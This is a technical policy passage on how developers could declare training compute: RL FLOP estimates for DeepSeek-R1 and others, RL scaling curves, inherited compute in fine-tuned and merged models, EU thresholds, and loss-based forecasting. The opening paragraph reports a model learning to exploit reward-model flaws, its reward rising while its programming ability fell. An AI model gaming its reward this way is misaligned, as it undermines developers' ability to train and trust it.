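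When no program can check an answer, a reward model scores it, and the counting rules differ in how they treat the reward model's compute. DeepSeek used reward models only for general questions, in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's second round of reinforcement learning, because it found that the model could otherwise learn to exploit their flaws. In one of its runs, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming, so ability can fall as reinforcement learning FLOP increases.

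### A fifth of pretraining, or a twenty-fifth

The first version of DeepSeek's paper did not give the number of questions or answers per step. Epoch AI used values from earlier DeepSeek work to estimate that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a fifth of V3's pretraining compute. The later version, published in *Nature* in 2025, gave both numbers and the chip-hours.

| | Epoch AI's estimate | DeepSeek's figures |
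| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| H800 chip-hours | about 500,000 | 101,000 |
| Share of V3's pretraining hours | 19% | 3.8% |

Including R1's own training and the preparation of its fine-tuning data, the total is 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.5% of the pretraining hours.

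The estimate and the published hours can't both be right. Running at their 16-bit peak for 101,000 hours, the chips would have performed 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the estimate. Even in 8-bit arithmetic, they would have needed 85% utilisation to reach it. Epoch AI warned that the batch size was its biggest source of uncertainty, but the example it gave was an error of a factor of two, and its figure for the number of answers was almost a hundred times too high.

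Epoch AI's estimate of the hours was too high by only a factor of five, because a second error partly cancelled the first. Epoch AI wrongly assumed that the chips would run about as efficiently as in pretraining. At its average of 4,000 tokens per answer, DeepSeek's 5.3 million answers would total 21 billion tokens and take 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is 0.2% of the pretraining compute, and it implies that the chips ran at less than 2% utilisation. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the compute would be 0.5% of pretraining and utilisation would be about 4%.

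Such low utilisation is plausible. DeepSeek generated answers in batches of 8,192 and made 16 updates from each batch. The 198 hours of training allowed about 18 minutes per batch. Epoch AI says DeepSeek serves R1 to users at 50 tokens a second, and at that speed one answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes. Many chips may have been idle until the longest answers were finished.

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.8% as many chip-hours as pretraining, but probably only 0.2% to 2% as many FLOP. The 2% figure assumes 20% utilisation. Declaring the number of tokens generated would have prevented most of this confusion.

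Under the 20% exemption that Erben and colleagues propose, DeepSeek would not have had to track the training that raised R1-Zero's AIME score by 62 points.

### Grok 4 and GPT-5

xAI went much further than DeepSeek. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reproduces a chart from the launch of its Grok 4 model in July 2025. The chart suggests that reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports xAI's claim that this was ten times the amount for Grok 3.

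At the launch, Elon Musk also claimed that total training had grown tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4, R&D World reported. The second increase is hard to reconcile with the chart. If Grok 3 and Grok 4 had the same pretraining, multiplying reinforcement learning by ten until it equalled pretraining would have raised the total only 1.8 times. For the total to grow tenfold, pretraining must have grown tenfold too. The chart could also measure chip time rather than FLOP. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's utilisation ranges, equal chip time would mean half as many FLOP for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

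OpenAI probably used less total compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, although GPT-5 is better at many useful tasks, including coding. Epoch AI roughly estimates that reasoning training lets a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training.

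Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI chose a smaller model because reasoning training takes many experiments and much specially prepared data. Both would have taken longer with a model the size of GPT-4.5, and competitors were pressing OpenAI to release something soon. This account is an outsider's inference, and the tenfold figure rests on limited data and varies by benchmark. The comparison also covers only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5. Even so, an assessor who ranked the two models' capabilities by declared training compute would probably have put them in the wrong order.

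No leading developer seems to have published a model's reinforcement learning compute, so the evidence for 2026 models is indirect. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concluded that reasoning training would probably catch up with the largest training runs by 2026 and then grow no faster than they do. Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If these extrapolations held, reinforcement learning may account for half or more of a leading model's training compute, though the share could be much smaller for any particular model.

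### A curve with a ceiling

Pretraining loss falls smoothly as compute grows. Success at reinforcement learning tasks can't rise above 100%, and in practice it levels off much earlier. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to measure the shape of this curve. They trained mainly an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. The share it solved followed

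S = S₀ + (M − S₀) / (1 + (H/C)^k)

S₀ is the share solved at the start, M is the ceiling, C is the compute spent so far, H is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. Khatri and colleagues measured values of k around 2. At that value, doubling the compute from H to 2H takes the model from 50% to 80% of the possible gain. Doubling it from 5H to 10H adds less than 3 percentage points.

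The curve predicts later results well once part of the run is complete. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their longest run, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000 chip-hours. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another.

But a different recipe can have a different ceiling. Calculating the model's last layer in 32-bit arithmetic raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because small rounding differences between the generation and training software had been distorting the updates. Two newer update formulas also raised the ceiling substantially. Larger batches and longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so the recipe that looks better in a short run may be worse in a long one.

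Model size mattered even more. A larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute.

An assessor can't just add up the separate effects of declared ingredients. When Khatri and colleagues combined all their best choices and then undid them one at a time, the performance ceiling hardly moved. Restoring the older update formula mainly made training less efficient, lowering k from 2.01 to 1.77. The 32-bit layer made a large difference in the original recipe but very little in the improved one.

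These predictions also apply only to problems like those in the training set. With small batches, scores on other mathematics tests stopped improving while the score on the held-out problems kept rising.

### Why the two kinds of FLOP don't add up

Epoch AI argues that a FLOP of reasoning training improves capability much more than a FLOP of pretraining. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, against 48% for GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. The extra training likely took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Ord, by contrast, calls the scaling of reinforcement learning "breathtakingly inefficient". He estimates from OpenAI's published charts that raising an AIME score from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

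Both can be right, because Epoch AI considers the gain per FLOP and Ord considers the gain per tenfold increase in compute. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute. Raising reinforcement learning compute from 1 unit to 10 increases the total by 9%, while raising it from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the total by 5.5. On Ord's logarithmic trend, both steps improve the score by the same amount, as long as the model is not near its ceiling. The same gain in capability can therefore correspond to a small or a very large increase in the declared total.

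R1's total training compute is almost useless for predicting its capability. All the reinforcement learning and fine-tuning added at most about 3% to V3's pretraining FLOP, assuming a utilisation of up to 20%. On Denain's trend of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that would raise the GPQA Diamond score by less than a fifth of a point, but R1 scored 12.4 points higher than V3.

Even a separate count of reinforcement learning compute is not enough, because a model can also acquire reasoning skills through fine-tuning. R1's fine-tuning set had about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, and two or three passes over it took less than 0.1% of the pretraining compute. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1, and its reinforcement learning stage used around 10²³ FLOP, under 1% of its base model's pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates that the same stage for Microsoft's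 Phi-4-reasoning used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of its base model's pretraining compute. Both models had first been fine-tuned on reasoning chains generated by other companies' models.

### Computation at answering time

Reasoning models also take more compute to run. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model that Anthropic probably built it from, and found that reinforcement learning helped somewhat at the same answer length. Most of the improvement came from answers about 30 times as long, and the earlier model could not have made good use of the extra length.

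He finds that using a hundred times more compute to answer often raises a score from 20% to 80%. In the middle of that range, doubling the tokens would add about 9 points. The slope varies, and some models level off below 80%. He also finds that OpenAI's o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to get the same results on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench, so how the two models compare depends on how many tokens each may use.

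Another way to use compute is to generate several answers and take the most common one. This raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. The paper mentions 16 answers in one place and 64 in another, so a reader can't be sure how much compute the higher score took. Epoch AI points out that o3 also does significantly better when it can use tools, with no additional training.

A predicted score needs a stated inference budget: the maximum tokens per answer, the number of attempts, the method of choosing among them and the tools available. The assessor can estimate the FLOP from the number of tokens and active parameters. Someone who wants to misuse a model may use far more compute per answer than a benchmark allows, so scores at two or three budgets would be more useful than a score at one.

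### What to declare for each stage

For each round of reinforcement learning, the developer should declare the tokens generated and the tokens used for updates, with the FLOP for each. An assessor could check those totals against the number of steps, questions per step, answers per question and the maximum answer length. The developer should also declare chip-hours and the number format for each part of the work, since Nvidia generated Llama-Nemotron's answers in 8-bit arithmetic and updated its weights in 16-bit. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) treats the compute for generating answers as a quantity to scale in its own right.

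The developer should also report the model's score on held-out problems at several points in the run, with the total compute used up to each point. An assessor could then fit Khatri and colleagues' curve to these scores and estimate how close the model is to its ceiling. This would be a better guide to the value of further training than the final compute figure alone.

The task domains matter because the gains are uneven across them. R1's reasoning questions comprised 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, plus 8,000 software bugs to fix. The table compares R1's and V3's scores, in percent.

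| Test | What it tests | V3 | R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 36.2 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 88.5 | 90.8 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 86.1 | 83.3 |

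V3 had been trained on the output of an R1 model, so the table probably understates what reinforcement learning contributed. DeepSeek attributes R1's weaker results in software engineering to the small amount of reinforcement learning data for such tasks. A developer that used the same number of FLOP to train on software exploits could produce a very different model. The declaration should therefore specify the number of problems and generated tokens in each domain, whether programs, reward models or people scored the answers, and any task that resembles a capability of concern.

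## Models built on earlier models: whose compute is declared

Most of DeepSeek-R1's ability came from DeepSeek-V3, and R1's own training added at most about 3% to V3's pretraining compute. The same company trained both models, so it could have declared the total compute for both. When a different company carries out the last stage of training, its declaration may cover only that stage.

Besides fine-tuning, a developer can reuse existing weights in several ways. Continued pretraining resumes next-token prediction, usually on newer or more specialised text. Pruning deletes layers or other parts of a model, and a short training run then repairs the damage. Merging combines the weights of models that share an architecture, for example by averaging them. A developer can also build a mixture of experts from the feed-forward blocks of separate models.

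If a developer prunes the smallest Llama 3.1 model to 4 billion parameters and trains the result on 100 billion tokens, that run takes 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.3% of the compute used to train the original. Declaring parameters and tokens separately would not reveal the earlier training, because a weaker 4-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens would have the same figures.

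### Composer 2

Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, released a programming model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming the model it was built on. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a user intercepted the editor's traffic within hours of the release and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which confirmed the connection in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) reports that Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted the company should have named the base model from the start.

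The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) names the base model as Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Cursor continued its pretraining on a mixture consisting mostly of code, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated editor sessions. The report describes details as small as the rounding of 4-bit numbers, but gives no token counts, chip-hours or FLOP. The only compute figure comes from a Cursor executive, Lee Robinson. According to VentureBeat, he said that roughly a quarter of the total compute came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training.

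Converting those shares into FLOP requires an estimate for the base. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5*, a catalogue page, describes the model as Kimi-K2-Base with continued pretraining on about 15 trillion text and visual tokens. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 gives 15.5 trillion tokens for the original run. With 32 billion active parameters in both stages, the base took

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³ + 1.5 × 10¹³) = 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

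If that is a quarter of the total, Cursor added 1.8 × 10²⁵ and the whole lineage took 2.3 × 10²⁵.

These figures are rough. They leave out Moonshot's post-training, which Cursor probably inherited, since *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) states that the released checkpoints are post-trained. Robinson may also have meant chip time rather than FLOP. In that case, if Cursor's training ran at half the utilisation of Moonshot's, as is plausible for reinforcement learning, Cursor added only about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the total was 1.5 × 10²⁵.

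The Decoder reports the quarter as a share of pretraining, not of all compute. That would mean Cursor continued the pretraining on more than 90 trillion tokens, three times as many as Moonshot used in its two stages combined, so VentureBeat's version is much easier to believe.

### What the added compute bought

In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5, which started from the same Kimi checkpoint. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* puts the company's own training at 85% of the model's compute. In *Cursor Composer 2.5 Review 2026*, the review site Build Fast with AI reads Cursor's chart as splitting the remaining 15% equally between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, which fits their nearly equal token counts. On the estimate above, Cursor added 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for a total of 3.9 × 10²⁵.

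The scores in the table are percentages. Terminal-Bench tests work at the command line, SWE-bench Multilingual tests software repairs in several programming languages, and CursorBench is based on the work of Cursor's own engineers. In the Kimi K2.5 column, the figures in brackets are Moonshot's own results and the rest are Cursor's measurements.

| | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
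| Estimated total FLOP | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 (50.8) | 61.7 | 69.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 (73.0) | 73.7 | 79.8 |
| CursorBench-3 | 36.0 | 61.3 | – |
| CursorBench 3.1 | – | 52.2 | 63.2 |

Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than its base on CursorBench-3. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it gained almost 9 points using Cursor's measurement of the base's score, but less than 1 point using Moonshot's. The large gain came on the test that most resembles the model's training, since Cursor trained it in simulated sessions of its own editor.

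Sanger told Bloomberg that the model would not help with taxes or write poems. About three quarters of its 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute went into programming, so an assessor who put the full figure into a formula for general ability would overestimate that ability. Using only the base model's 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would underestimate its programming ability.

The base model's scores as a coding agent don't reliably predict the final model's abilities either. Cursor ignored such benchmarks when it chose a base, because it finds that reinforcement learning can change those abilities drastically. It instead compared candidates on coding knowledge, how well they kept track of a file through many edits, and loss on its private code. Cursor also continued pretraining copies of a smaller Qwen model for three different lengths, then ran identical reinforcement learning on each. The copies with lower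 loss earned higher rewards. That supports declaring the loss at the end of one training stage, before the next begins, although Cursor did not choose its base on loss alone. DeepSeek V3.2 had lower loss on Cursor's code than Kimi K2.5 but scored 68.9% on coding knowledge, against Kimi's 83.2%.

### One lineage, three totals

DeepSeek-V3.1, released in August 2025, is a simpler case because DeepSeek published the token counts. The company continued pretraining V3's base model on 630 billion tokens with a context of about 32,000 tokens, and on 209 billion with a context of about 128,000. The usual formula gives 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about 6% of V3's compute. But that formula leaves out attention, which at these context lengths takes more operations than the formula counts. If the training text filled the context, the run took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or a seventh of V3's compute with attention included.

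A model made by merging earlier models can have almost no compute in its last run. *Assembly of Experts* (Klagges and others, 2025) describes one from the German firm TNG Technology Consulting. The firm took the routed experts from R1 and the other weights from V3-0324, a version of V3 with newer post-training, and did no further training. The merged model, R1T Chimera, performed at about R1's level while writing about 40% fewer tokens. Even averaging all 671 billion weights would take only a few trillion operations, which an H100 at peak speed can do in milliseconds.

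The next table shows the compute of each lineage, counted in three ways, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP. All the counts use the simple formula, with the upper estimate for R1's own training. They exclude the post-training of V3.1 and V3-0324.

| Model | Last developer's or last stage's compute | Parents' totals added together | Shared ancestors counted once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.19 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
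| Composer 2 | 18 | 23 | 23 |
| R1T Chimera | almost 0 | 6.7 | 3.4 |

Adding the parents' totals for Chimera counts V3's pretraining twice, although it happened once and both parents learned the same things from it. The last column is the best of the three for prediction, but it still fails for a pruned model. The 4-billion-parameter Llama, for example, would have a slightly higher lineage total than its parent but half the parameters to hold what the parent learned.

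### Merged models and assembled experts

For merged models, Erben and colleagues propose counting each unique piece of compute once. For a mixture of experts assembled from separate models, they would use the compute of the largest model instead of the sum.

The two rules can give very different totals for the same training. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, makes four copies, and trains each on a different subject with another 5 × 10²⁴, bringing each copy's total to 9 × 10²⁴. If the developer averages the copies into one model, the unique compute is 2.4 × 10²⁵. If the developer joins them as experts, the largest model has 9 × 10²⁴, which is below the European threshold. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this loophole, which lets a developer assemble something larger from components that are each under the limit.

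The European Commission's guidelines close this gap, at least on paper. They count the compute behind any weights that a developer merges or uses as a starting point, with no exception for assembled experts. They don't say how to treat a shared ancestor, but a cumulative total of the compute used can hardly include the same run twice. On that reading, the assembled model's total would be 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

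In one 2025 study, the summed compute of a model's components was a good guide to its capability, unlike the compute of its largest component. *FlexOlmo*, by Shi and others at the Allen Institute for AI, trained experts separately on different collections of text and joined them to a model trained on public data. Over 31 tasks, the combined model did 41% better on average, in relative terms, than the public model alone. It also beat an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same FLOP. There is still a case for declaring only the largest component's compute, because a model assembled from one expert trained on medicine and another trained on law may be no better at medicine than the medical expert was.

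FlexOlmo, however, trained each expert alongside a frozen copy of the public model, which prepared the experts to work together. Experts from unrelated projects may combine less well. An assessor would have to see the assembled model's results, or at least know how the developer trained the components and the router.

### The one-third rule

When a company modifies somebody else's model, the European Commission generally treats it as the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. Cursor's estimated 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is nine times that limit, and even the lower estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ is more than four times. Inherited compute matters if the lower estimate is right, because Cursor's own training would then be just below the 10²⁵ threshold and the compute used to train the Kimi base would take the total over it.

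The Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. It expects a modification that reaches the limit to change a model's properties significantly, but concedes that few currently do so. The limit is far too high to be a useful guide to capability. Another company could have given V3 all of R1's additional training with about a tenth of the compute needed to reach the limit, and making Chimera took almost no compute.

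A series of small modifications could also escape the limit. If four companies in turn each add 30% to the compute of the model they receive, and each compares its added compute only with that model's total, none passes the limit. Yet the final model has nearly three times the original compute.

Even a company that does pass the limit has to document only its modification. An assessor needs the original developer's file as well.

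The rule doesn't apply to a developer that keeps developing its own model. The Commission treats everything the same provider does to a model after the large pretraining run as part of that model's lifecycle. On that reading, V3, R1 and V3.1 are a single model, although R1 scored twice as high as V3 on competition mathematics. The provider must keep its documentation up to date, but an assessor should ask for a separate entry for each released version.

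### A base whose compute is unknown

If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission replaces the limit with a third of the relevant threshold: 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the base counts as a systemic-risk model, and 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't. For a base above the relevant threshold, this is the lowest the true limit could be. A company that adds 10²⁴ FLOP to a base doesn't become a provider if it knows the base took 9 × 10²⁴, but it does if it knows nothing about the base, so modifiers have a reason to ask for the figure.

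An error in the estimate of a base model's compute harms a prediction more when the base is a larger share of the total. If the estimate for V3 were too low by half, the total for V3.1 would be too low by almost half, because V3 accounts for almost all of it. Kimi accounts for only a quarter of the total for Cursor's model, so the same error would matter much less if Cursor had declared its addition in FLOP. But Cursor gave a percentage, so any error in the Kimi estimate produces the same percentage error in the estimate of Cursor's addition.

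For most purposes, an assessor who can test the base model doesn't need to know its training compute. Anyone can download Kimi K2.5 and measure it, so the assessor only has to predict the effect of Cursor's training. If the base model is closed, the assessor has to rely on scores from that model's developer. A company that fine-tunes a closed model on its owner's servers may never hold the weights, so it can't supply much beyond the model's name and version.

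### What to declare about ancestors

A declaration should list every ancestor of the model back to the first pretraining run, including each parent of a merge. Model names are too vague, because "Kimi K2" can mean the base model or a post-trained version. The declaration should identify each exact checkpoint by a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the weights file. Changing a single weight changes the hash completely, so hashes can identify checkpoints but can't show that one model descends from another. If the base model's weights are closed, the developer can give the owner's version identifier instead.

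For each step, the developer should state the method, the active parameters, the number of tokens, the subject of the data and the compute added, in FLOP. Percentages and multiples can be ambiguous because readers may not know what they are relative to. For example, Cursor has announced a successor, trained from scratch, with ten times more total compute. That means about 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the comparison includes the Kimi base, or about 3.3 × 10²⁶ if it does not.

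For a merge, the developer should say which weights came from which parent and in what proportion. If a model was pruned, the developer should give its parameter count before and after pruning.

The declaration should also give the immediate base's scores on the same tests, run the same way as for the finished model. Cursor's and Moonshot's scores for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual differ by 8 points, almost as much as the whole gain Cursor measured on that test from Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2.

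## GPT-4 and OLMo: declaring the training loss and the results of smaller models

Before choosing a base model, Cursor compared the candidates' loss on its own code and ran trials on a smaller model. OpenAI had also relied on loss and results from smaller models for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, its training compute and almost everything about its data, but explains how OpenAI predicted the model's performance from much smaller ones.

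### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, with up to 10,000 times less compute. It measured each one's loss on code from its internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data, and fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute, b is negative and c is the floor, like E in the earlier loss formula. Subtracting c and taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, log(L − c) = log a + b log C, which a forecaster can extend to larger models. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from the run, and reports that it predicted the final loss with high accuracy.

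OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. For a group of problems, it fitted

−mean(log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

The GPT-4 Technical Report left out the 15 hardest HumanEval coding problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Its forecasts of GPT-4's performance were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

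This law forecasts the mean logarithm of the pass rate, which differs from an ordinary test score. If a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10%, its average pass rate is 50%, but the mean of the logarithms corresponds to 30%. The law also applies only if every small model solves every problem at least once, given enough attempts. It therefore can't cover tasks that none of the small models can solve, and some of the capabilities that most worry an assessor are probably of that kind.

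Extrapolation would have failed on a task called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge if a bet was worth taking given the odds, even when the outcome suggested otherwise. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. An assessor with only the smaller models' scores would have predicted a further decline.

OpenAI's plots set GPT-4's compute to 1 and give the other models' compute as fractions of that. Outsiders can repeat the fit from these fractions, because the forecast depends only on ratios of compute. But OpenAI measured the loss on its private code, where nobody outside the company could test another model, so an outsider who predicted the loss correctly would not have known whether that loss was good. If OpenAI had published the loss on a public text and the FLOP of each small model, an outsider could have forecast GPT-4's loss during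 training and compared it with the losses of other companies' models.

One outsider tried to forecast GPT-4's loss without a declared training loss or results from smaller models. *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4* compares the forecast of 1.87 per word with an estimate of 1.85 made after release. The agreement is weak evidence for the method, because the forecaster derived the 1.85 from GPT-4's MMLU score using the same correlation between loss and MMLU as in the forecast. The method also assumed that GPT-4 contained no significant algorithmic advances, which an assessor can't take for granted.

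### Forecasts that outsiders can check

Open projects publish what OpenAI withheld. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, releases copies of its models saved during training, which Springer and colleagues needed to find out when extra pretraining does harm. Marin, which began at Stanford and now belongs to the non-profit Open Athena, also publishes its training logs during each run and registers forecasts in advance.

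Marin's Delphi suite consists of dense models trained with the same recipe, using 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. *About Delphi* reports that the largest has 25 billion parameters and 628 billion training tokens, and that its final loss was within 0.2% of a forecast that used 300 times less compute than the run. Marin then trained a mixture of experts with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, on a trillion tokens. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives the forecast loss as 2.252, and the model's actual loss was lower. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, reports that this run and a later one with 10 trillion tokens came within 1% of their targets.

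Even a 1% error matters because the floor makes up most of the loss. For a well-balanced run of 10²³ FLOP, the refitted loss formula equates a 1% error with a factor of about 1.7 in compute, and a 0.2% error with about 11%. These conversions are rough because Marin used different text and a different recipe, but they suggest that the Delphi forecast was very good and the later ones only fairly good.

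Marin's largest model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and finished pretraining in November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announces a public forecast of the model's score on Paloma, a standard collection of test texts, based on runs 300 times smaller. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026), written a few weeks into the run, reports that training was following the predictions. But the team planned to keep improving the model during training and so described the forecast as a lower bound on performance, which the model could beat without confirming the scaling law behind it.

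Published logs also reveal faults that a single declared loss would hide. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that when Marin trained an earlier 32-billion-parameter model, the last stage of training revealed contamination from a mathematics dataset and a shift in the training loss caused by how the program shuffled the data. The shuffling problem is a good reason to declare the loss on held-out text instead.

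### What the loss captures and what it misses

Marin's largest Delphi model and its 129-billion-parameter mixture of experts each used about 10²³ FLOP, but Hall puts the advantage of the newer recipe at 6.7 times in theory and 3.6 times in practice on Marin's chips. The training loss reflects that advantage, along with the split between parameters and tokens, the filtering of the data, and the damage from repeated data and low precision. An assessor who has the loss can skip the two steps of the prediction that estimate it.

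OpenAI now argues for publishing this figure. In the late-2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to set shared limits. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. On OpenAI's main test text, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8, which lowers perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.2.

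The test text is again company code, according to *Hindustan Times*, so other developers can't measure their own models on it. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief objects that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. Losses may not be comparable even within one project. Dial warns against comparing the training losses of Marin's two earlier mixtures of experts, because one trained on more code, which is easier to predict.

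If a developer has measured loss on the wrong text, an assessor may be able to convert it to loss on the right one. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* found that a shifted power law relates the losses on two datasets, and that it held at 20 times the largest compute used for the fit. A developer could report the losses of a few small models on both its private text and a public text, and the assessor could use them to convert the large model's private-text loss to a public-text loss. The conversion has to be fitted to that developer's own models, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that such relations depend on the pretraining data.

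Bits per byte was meant to make losses comparable across tokenizers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, passes on a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for its change of tokenizer after GPT-4. If the tokens became longer, the curve would understate the later models' progress.

Models may train on a public test text and memorise it. A text written after the developer collected its training data avoids this, but using a new text every year would break the comparison with older models. Open checkpoints help because anyone can run them on the new text and see how their scores relate to those on the old one.

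The most serious gap is that training loss misses the capability gained in post-training. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 is far more capable. According to Mint's *Explained*, OpenAI itself lists as a weakness of the metric that reasoning before answering greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. For a reasoning model, the assessor therefore also needs the declaration to include details of reinforcement learning.

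### From loss to test scores

Schaeffer and others argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, its score goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. Scoring each digit separately would have shown steady improvement from the start.

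Du and others replied in 2024 that on some tasks models perform no better than chance until their pretraining loss falls below a certain level, even when the scoring gives partial credit. If that is right, loss is still a better guide to capability than compute, but developers can't locate that level from small models whose losses are all above it.

OpenAI's experience supports the pessimistic reading. Pachocki writes that nobody could predict the losses at which strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared. He expects more abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.7, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A company can therefore forecast its next model's loss without knowing what the model will be able to do.

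Prediction is easier for ordinary benchmarks. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of one Delphi model, explains a two-step forecast. Marin first predicts a "soft" score, such as the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, then converts it into accuracy with an S-curve fitted to other developers' models. Below about 10²¹ FLOP, accuracy stays near chance while the probabilities improve smoothly, so an assessor would learn almost nothing from a declaration that gave only the accuracy of small models.

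Within one recipe, predicting capability through the probability of a reference answer may not be much better than predicting it directly from compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) compared the two approaches on generated answers and found that using compute gave slightly larger errors when the model had few attempts at each problem, but slightly smaller errors when it had many.

Averaging the loss over all the test text also discards useful information. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models to track how the gaps in loss between different test texts change with scale, which an overall loss doesn't show. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts a range for benchmark accuracy, instead of a single figure, from the probabilities of individual tokens and the model's earlier scores. A developer could make such predictions possible by declaring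 the loss for each kind of text, or the probability of each token in a public text.

### A reference ladder

A reference ladder is a series of smaller models trained with the same recipe as the declared model. The ladder needs at least three models, because the curve OpenAI used has three constants. For each model, the developer declares the parameters, tokens and FLOP, the loss in bits per byte on an agreed public text, and the results on agreed tests. In this invented example, the declared model will use 10²⁵ FLOP, and all the models train on 20 tokens per parameter. The pass rates are averages of the kind OpenAI used.

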